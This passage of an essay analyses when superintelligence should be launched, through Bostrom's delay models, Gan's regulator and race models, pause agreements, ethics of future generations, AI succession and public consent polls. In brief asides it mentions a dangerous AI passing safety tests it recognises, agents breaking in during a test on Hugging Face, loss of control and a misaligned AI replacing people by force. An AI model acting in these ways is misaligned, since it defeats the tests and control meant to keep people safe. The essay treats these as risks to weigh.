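| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research is very fast, people needn't wait long for it to finish. When it is very slow, waiting gains them so little that they should usually launch at once. Waiting longest makes sense when the starting risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If the risk is 99% and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

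The next table starts from a risk of 50% and adds one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Delay if risk falls 10% a year | Risk left at launch | Delay if risk falls 1% a year | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% | None | 50% |
| Plus 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 15% | 29.1 years | 37% |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% | None | 50% |
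| Plus risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% | 4.4 years | 48% |

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest and that this holds under different assumptions. The table supports him fairly well when the risk falls by 10% a year. When it falls by 1%, the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on guesses about discounting and the quality of future life. In every row, the chance of extinction at launch is at least 15%, far above the limits that Kent and Price discussed.

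Risk aversion in these models applies to length of life, not money. Bostrom uses a level of risk aversion typical in health economics, which makes a life twice as long about 1.67 times as good. Someone with this preference would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, but would accept the flip if winning tripled it. For anyone who would refuse that bet too, the optimal wait is longer than the table shows.

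The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the simplified calculation, someone with a 6% yearly chance of dying, roughly that of an 80-year-old, should want a launch once the risk falls to 38%. Someone with a 0.2% chance should want to wait until it falls to about 2%, or a somewhat higher level because their death rate will rise while they wait. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch because they have less to lose or less time to wait. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to bring the date forward.

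Bostrom rejects one argument for building superintelligence later, which is that life after about 70 adds little because a person has had a full life by then. One of his reasons is that this confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

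### A pause once AGI exists

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the years before anyone has AGI from a deliberate pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors, then slow down after they solve the easier problems.

In one scenario AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. It next falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months and by 25% over the following year. After that it falls by 5% a year for five years, and by 2% a year from then on. A starting risk of 50% would develop like this:

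- 39% when AGI arrives
- 27% after 3.6 months of the pause
- 20% after another year

The best pause lasts 1.3 years, because progress after that would be too slow to justify waiting longer. If the starting risk were 20%, the best pause would be about nine months, and if it were 95%, five years.

If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best plan in this scenario would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. They would launch five years sooner, but with an extinction risk of 26% instead of 20%. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry depends on the size of the burst of progress at the start of the pause, which he assumed. If researchers learned little from the real system that they couldn't learn from earlier ones, rushing to build it would just give them less time.

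A pause also leaves time for tests. Bostrom assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals the risk it poses, so a system with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time and one with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. Leaving aside improvements between tests, the safer system would then be 64 times as likely to pass three in a row:

0.8³ / 0.2³ = 64

In the five-year scenario with an unknown starting risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In other scenarios it shortens the pause, because good results make people confident enough to launch. Testing is only an improvement if dangerous systems tend to fail the tests, and a dangerous system that recognized them might pass.

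### Objections to the model

One reader objected to the 97% result by restating it. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so by the simple inequality it would be worth building. Most people would find that monstrous. A 97% chance of extinction seems even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

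Bostrom replied that the inequality shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that his later models take more into account, and suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead. Some people object to very unequal outcomes, even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

This answers the complaint about the 97%, but the reader pointed out that the launch dates recommended by the timing models also carry high risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the basic model's best launch date leaves a 32% chance of extinction. Few people would kill 32% of humanity to give the rest very long lives. Patients accept operations with that risk of death, but they are deciding only for themselves.

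Other readers objected that ordinary medicine might extend lives before superintelligence does. Bostrom agrees that this could justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that aging would slow by 90% starting in five years, waiting 50 years would be about as deadly as waiting 9.5 years is now (5 + 45 × 0.1). In the simplified calculation, cutting the annual death rate from 2.5% to 0.25% means people should wait until the risk from launching falls to 2.4%, instead of 20%. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait grows from about 9 years to 30.

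He gives no probability for such a breakthrough. In his replies, Bostrom said that progress on longevity has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counts this as another reason to pause as late as possible. His answer is convincing for people in their eighties. But the average person in his model has 40 years left. Increasingly capable AI would be helping medicine throughout that time, yet his main tables assume that death rates wouldn't fall at all.

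Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, objected that people care about more than how long and how well they live. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for aging parents favors haste, even though concern for children favors waiting, and that AI could explain the world to people better than anyone does now. He left the wish for humanity to continue for a separate analysis of existential risk, which he may never write. He regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a fuller ethical theory.

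Another critic complained that the paper often drops this qualification, for example when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without saying for whom. The complaint is fair, because even a modest concern for humanity's future changes the best launch date considerably. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date in the original model is after eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up 112 of those years allows a wait of about 11 years, which reduces the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

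### Does waiting make AI safer?

All these dates depend on how quickly waiting lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* what a regulator can promise without knowing this. Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among paying customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

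The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of control over AI. Gan measures the danger with a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard rate = (danger of running the present model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

S measures accumulated safety knowledge, and the danger halves each time S rises by 0.69. Moving more slowly means running each model for more months, which adds risk, and it doesn't change the danger of the advances themselves. A slowdown in which nobody learned anything about safety would therefore raise the total risk.

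At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, most of it in the last three months. Gan compares this with a rule called "learn-then-replay", under which the laboratory stops advancing for a year and spends all its computing power on safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then follow its original path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. Every advance comes exactly a year late, and the risk of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get nothing until the period ends after 30 months, and over five years they receive 13% less value than they otherwise would.

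The 75% and the 8% both depend on assumptions. Gan took the 75%, the 18 months and the one-year limit on delay from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and warns that they are not estimates. The effectiveness of safety research comes from another judgment in that example, that a year of strict supervision would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. To match that drop, a month of safety research at the usual level has to remove 8.3% of all later danger. That is about 64% a year, compared with 10% in the case that Bostrom calls moderate. If safety research works that well, waiting is well worthwhile. If the risk at full speed were 5% and everything else stayed in proportion, the same rule would leave a risk of about 0.3%.

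Gan also shows how the plan could fail. The regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 5% a month and allows a delay of at most a year because a rival could otherwise catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from running the final model would be 57 times that ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. Even with all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, which adds up to about 17 months. The laboratory has only 30 months to do this and build the AI. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both limits. Learn-then-replay can meet them only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and the 8% risk is for exactly that level.

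The rule also assumes that lessons from a weaker AI will still protect people from a much stronger one, which Yudkowsky and Soares's side of the debate doubts. Bostrom prefers a late pause because he expects researchers to learn most from the finished system. But in his model the danger arises only when people launch the AI. In Gan's model it begins while the laboratory is still training and running the AI, so a disaster could happen before a late pause begins. The attack on Hugging Face supports Gan's assumption, since the agents broke in during a test.

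### When rivals don't wait

A developer that waits alone may achieve nothing. If it waits for the risk from its own system to fall from 50% to 20%, but a rival launches a system with a 50% risk, everybody still faces at least a 50% risk.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says leads are now only a few months long, too short for the 1.3-year pause in his scenario. Governments could impose a longer pause, at the risk of driving the work abroad or into military programs. An international ban could prevent some of this, but it might require intrusive enforcement and might never end. For example, if the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group may have its own reasons to put off the launch.

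He also warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so AI would leap ahead when the pause ended. One reader objected that most of these problems would come from a failed pause. That is true, but people deciding whether to attempt a pause can't be sure it will succeed.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a race between two countries. The follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. This gives the leader time for some caution, but a rule that makes the leader's own AI safer can still raise the risk for the world. A monthly limit on risk does this because it slows the leader late in development and lets the follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous.

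If both countries pause, neither falls behind and both are safer, but each is still tempted to advance in secret. In Gan's model, an agreement can last as long as the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating doesn't outweigh either country's gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could catch up more quickly as time passes. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 after two years. As this time shrinks, the other country has less time to respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring. Below 6.9 months, the burden is too great for the agreement to last.

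| Conditions | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

These durations also come from an illustrative scenario, and they are far shorter than the nine-year wait in Bostrom's example or the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed for the United States and China. Growing computing power shortens the agreement, so limiting the supply of chips should make it last longer. Even when an agreement is possible, both countries may keep racing because each expects the other to continue.

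In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may advance. This addresses the race directly, because a company that stops at a shared limit doesn't fall behind others that stop there too. By Gan's reasoning, the companies would also have to be able to detect cheating early enough to respond. They would need a limit that inspectors can check, and inspectors can count the chips a company uses more easily than they can measure the danger its AI poses.

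## Future generations and consent

How long people should wait for a superintelligence and how much risk they should accept depend on whose interests count. Suppose a superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but if it works, people now alive will live another 400 years on average instead of 40. Suppose also, for the moment, that they must build it now or never.

The person-affecting view, on which Bostrom based his launch dates, in practice counts only people alive today. A decision this large would change who meets whom and which children they have, so almost all the people born much later would be different people depending on what we chose. An impersonal view also counts the good lives of possible future people.

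Suppose that without the AI humanity would last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at any time. Suppose also that a successful AI would give the present generation its extra years and change nothing for later ones. The expected years of life are then:

| Whose years count | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 0.32 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| People alive now and later | About 8,000 trillion | About 7,200 trillion |

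On the person-affecting view, the gamble is well worth taking. It would be worthwhile even if the AI added only four and a half years to the average life, since a 90% chance of 44.5 more years is worth about as much as a certain 40. On the impersonal view, the gamble is far from worthwhile, because people alive now gain about 2.6 trillion years while future people lose 800 trillion. Even someone who gave a future person's year 1% of the weight of a living person's would have to refuse.

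The impersonal view sometimes favors building the AI. If humanity would otherwise die out within about 3,200 years, the gamble is worth taking on either view. It may also be worth taking if the AI protects people from other dangers. If humanity had a 30% chance of soon destroying itself without the AI, and the AI removed that risk but carried a 10% risk of its own, building it would raise the chance of survival from 70% to 90%.

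### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the best-known case for caution on the impersonal view. It starts with an estimate of the lives lost to delay, which taken alone seems to favor hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each of them, it would hold 10²³ people at a time, so each second of delay in settling it means that more than 10¹³ lives are never lived. Counting simulated people who run on computers raises the loss to about 10²⁹ lives per second.

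But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. A delay loses a tiny part of the future, and extinction loses all of it. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth a delay of:

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10 million years

By the same arithmetic, waiting one more year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should in practice just minimize existential risk.

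This greatly delays the best launch date. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the simplified calculation for existing people gave a wait of about nine years. If the annual loss from waiting is one part in a billion, rather than the 2.5% from deaths, the wait becomes about 168 years, by which time the risk is 1 in 100 million. Other dangers would shorten the wait. If humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying itself in some other way, and a superintelligence would end that danger, the best time to launch is after about 37 years, when the risk from launching has fallen to 1%.

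The case for caution also depends on people still being able to build the AI later. If building it now were humanity's only chance to reach the stars, and reaching them made the future 1,000 times as valuable, the impersonal view would justify a risk of extinction of up to 99.9% (1 − 1/1,000). So when waiting would mean losing the chance forever, the impersonal view can justify far more risk than the person-affecting one.

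Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. If nobody now alive will live to see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, a loss he put on roughly the same scale as world poverty and disease. But he saw no good reason to put the chance that some of them will live that long below 1%. They could gain enormously, so they would have strong reasons to want both safety and speed.

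### Possible people and tiny probabilities

Many people doubt that failing to create someone can be a loss, because a person who is never conceived isn't deprived of anything and can't complain. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued on similar grounds that humanity has no duty to keep itself going, and that nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose not to have children.

Defenders of the impersonal view answer that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. They can also point out that most people think it wrong to conceive a child who would live only in agony, although that child doesn't exist yet either. If the child's suffering counts against creating them, it seems odd that a happy child's joy can't count in favor. A person-affecting philosopher can reply that only the suffering child would exist to have a complaint. This is a real difference, but it doesn't explain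 why almost everyone would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if the people already alive lived out their lives in comfort.

This is partly because, as Kulveit argued against Bostrom, living people care about more than their own lives. If a person-affecting view counts these concerns, future generations matter, but only as much as living people want them to.

The other main objection is to multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes. In a 2013 paper Bostrom assumed that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, on average:

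10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 100 million lives

Taken literally, Bostrom's reasoning could justify killing 50 million people for a reduction in existential risk too small to measure. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls writing in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians using this reasoning to guide policy.

With the larger estimates of future population, which include space settlement or simulated minds, even a 10⁻³⁰ risk of global catastrophe can mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström (2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*) points out that crossing a street probably has a higher chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo led to the First World War. A rule against taking such risks would therefore forbid crossing the street, which makes it useless. Pascal's mugging raises the same difficulty.

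The 10% gamble avoids this objection, because 10% isn't tiny and people could live on Earth for a million years without interstellar travel. Häggström now considers future generations an "impractical detour" anyway. He asks why anyone should argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone we love by 2030. His argument is sufficient as long as living people have enough reason of their own to refuse the risk. But the 10% gamble would increase their expected years of life, so an argument against it has to appeal either to future people or to something other than expected years of life.

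### What extinction adds to the deaths

If a superintelligence killed everyone, more than 8 billion people would die, many of them perhaps in terror. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of humanity afterwards would be a further loss, beyond the deaths themselves.

Some people think the harm of extinction consists entirely of the suffering and early deaths, and not of the loss of future generations, so a disaster that killed everyone would be only slightly worse than one that killed all but a few. They can still regard extinction as the worst possible disaster, because it would have the most victims and might cause suffering that no other disaster would. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, for example, argued that people who knew humanity was about to end would lose interest in much of what makes life worthwhile, such as research whose results nobody would use.

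Others believe that the absence of humanity would be far worse than the deaths. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. The loss could be measured in happy lives, but it could also be the end of music, friendship and science, or of the only beings we know of that can act on moral reasons. On this view, extinction would be a tragedy even if an AI caused it by persuading everyone to stop having children. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

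A few philosophers think a world without people would be better. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. On this view, an empty world has an advantage and no drawback. Some environmentalists reach a similar conclusion because of the harm people do to other species. But nearly everyone in both groups rejects killing people to bring this about, so they would oppose an AI that wiped people out.

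In the 10% gamble, the first group must weigh 800 million expected deaths against the longer lives, and could reasonably accept the gamble. For the second group, much more is at stake. Few people are entirely certain which group is right, and someone who thinks there is even a modest chance that Parfit's view is correct has a strong reason to refuse the gamble, or at least to wait.

### AI successors

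The size of the loss also depends on what replaces humanity. A minority would accept capable AIs taking our place. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines our "mind children". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2023 that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it.

Some writers argue that intelligence, experience and achievement matter whether they belong to humans or machines. On this view, if AIs had richer lives than ours, preferring humans would be a prejudice in favor of our own species. They compare humans to parents, who don't usually think it a disaster that their children will outlive them and live differently. Some definitions of humanity reflect this view. Bostrom, for instance, has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI that had killed every human being. Two people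 who want to prevent "human extinction" may therefore want different outcomes.

One reply to the view that AI could be a worthy successor to humanity is that nobody knows whether an AI would have experiences. If it had none, it could fill the galaxy with factories and discoveries that no one would enjoy. Another is that the AI most likely to replace people by force is a misaligned one, which might pursue a goal as trivial as making paperclips. Replacement by force also differs from children outliving their parents because it would involve killing 8 billion people, and even a good life for the successor would hardly justify that.

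The person-affecting view, which favored the 10% gamble, gives a simple reason to reject AI succession, because AIs that don't exist yet have no claim on us, while the people they would replace do. Succession is harder to reject on the impersonal view, which weighed against the gamble, because enough happy AIs could outweigh the loss of humanity. Defenders of the impersonal view can answer that people and AIs might live side by side, and that waiting until we understand machine consciousness would lose almost nothing on a cosmic scale. This seems a good answer as long as waiting is possible. Someone who wants AI successors still has little reason to let an unexamined one take over.

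### Who may accept the risk

Even if the best available calculation favors taking the gamble on superintelligence, that alone doesn't entitle a company to take it on everybody's behalf, just as a surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still needs the patient's consent.

Häggström describes a taxi driver stuck at a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing you and your family. You would refuse. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. Both the possible benefits and the stakes are much larger, and nobody knows the probability. Altman has also asked few or none of the 8 billion people concerned, whereas the taxi driver asks his passengers.

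The taxi gamble is bad even on expected value, because the passengers stand to gain only five minutes. A closer comparison would be a driver who could get the whole family to a hospital that would add centuries to their lives. Some passengers might accept a 1% or even a 10% risk of dying on the way. But if one of them refused, the driver couldn't justify going ahead just by saying that the average passenger stood to gain.

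People also differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would tolerate for the sake of AI. He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save people from other threats. Häggström won't give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at more than 10%. He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, since 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49.

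Medical ethics requires informed consent, which includes the right to say no. Häggström doesn't think this rule works for a technology that affects everyone, because one refusal could stop any large project. Under such a rule, much of the technological progress that made people richer would never have happened. But without individual vetoes, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he sets the minimum at "a solid majority of the world's population".

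Majority consent worldwide would require well over 4 billion people to agree, and no institution can ask them. A vote in the United States, where several leading developers are based, would cover about 4% of humanity. Children and future generations couldn't take part in any vote. Voters would also struggle to be well informed when experts' estimates of the chance of doom run from under 0.01% to 99.9%. Majority consent would stop a handful of executives from gambling with everyone's lives, but if 60% of the world said yes, 3.2 billion people would still face a danger they had not accepted.

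### People who would have said yes

Refusing to build superintelligence also affects people who didn't agree to that choice. An 80-year-old might gladly accept a 10% risk for a chance at centuries of healthy life, and would probably die during a long delay. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that people endanger one another all the time. A driver may run somebody over, and anyone who goes outside might catch and spread a disease. Putting others at risk without their consent therefore can't always be wrong.

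Both points are correct, but a 10% chance of killing everyone is very different from everyday risks such as those of a trip to work. Everyday risks are tiny, and nearly everyone both imposes them and benefits from imposing them. Governments also restrict the larger ones, for example by banning drunk driving.

Another answer is that launching the AI creates a new danger, while refusing leaves people with the mortality they already had. A dying patient may try an experimental drug that could kill him, but not one with a 10% chance of starting a plague, even if his neighbors' refusal means he will die. This distinction is weaker if a government prevents willing people from building a cure. It still matters somewhat, because the danger from a superintelligence can't be limited to those who chose it.

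Suppose 60% of people would accept the 10% risk. Launching would then kill an expected 320 million people who had refused it. About 62 million people die each year, so if the AI could have saved them all, each year of delay would mean the deaths of roughly 37 million people who had accepted the risk. After almost nine years, those deaths would outnumber the expected deaths among people who had refused. By this measure, a short delay is easier to defend than a long one, particularly if people use it to lower the risk.

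So consent doesn't automatically favor refusing, and people who want a delay should be able to explain it to those who will die before it ends. But the 80-year-old's claim is a reason to give her a say in the decision, not to leave it to a company.

### What polls can show

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes public consent a condition for developing superintelligence. It calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that development can be done safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". The signers included Hinton and Bengio. The statement doesn't explain how to measure buy-in, or whether the support of one country would be enough.

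Polls suggest that it doesn't currently exist in the United States. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September survey of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. The share who said "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports similar results, with 63% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly.

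*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for Our World in Data, compares five surveys of attitudes to AI because the wording of a question can change the result. It includes only surveys that chose people at random, since polls that anyone can join may be badly misleading. One such poll found that 20% of young Americans called the Holocaust a myth, while a random sample found 3%. In all five surveys, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, though 37% chose the middle option.

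Roser also cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. He infers that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but we can't tell from their answers how large they think the risk is, because someone can be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction.

Opinion elsewhere is different. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), Gallup's own summary, notes high levels of worry in Western countries. But when Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, people were on balance more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The two organizations surveyed different countries and asked different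 questions, and a person can like using AI and still worry about where it is heading.

None of these polls asked whether people would accept a particular risk of extinction in return for a particular benefit. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want a superintelligence in 20 years, and liking chatbots doesn't imply accepting a 10% chance of death. Häggström expects that most people would think it absurd to be asked whether they'd accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He may be right, but nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of the world's population.

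A more useful poll would describe the risks and possible benefits, include an option to wait, and compare the answers of old and young people in rich and poor countries. Even then, a single conversation with an AI might change people's answers, because AI easily shifts opinions on policy. If an AI company's own chatbot had persuaded them, a majority in favor would be poor evidence of consent.

Polls are better at showing that consent is missing than that it exists. Only 8% of Americans say AI is developing too slowly, so a company can't plausibly claim that the public wants faster development. Nor can it cite its many users as evidence of consent, because they agreed to use a product and had no say in what the company builds next.
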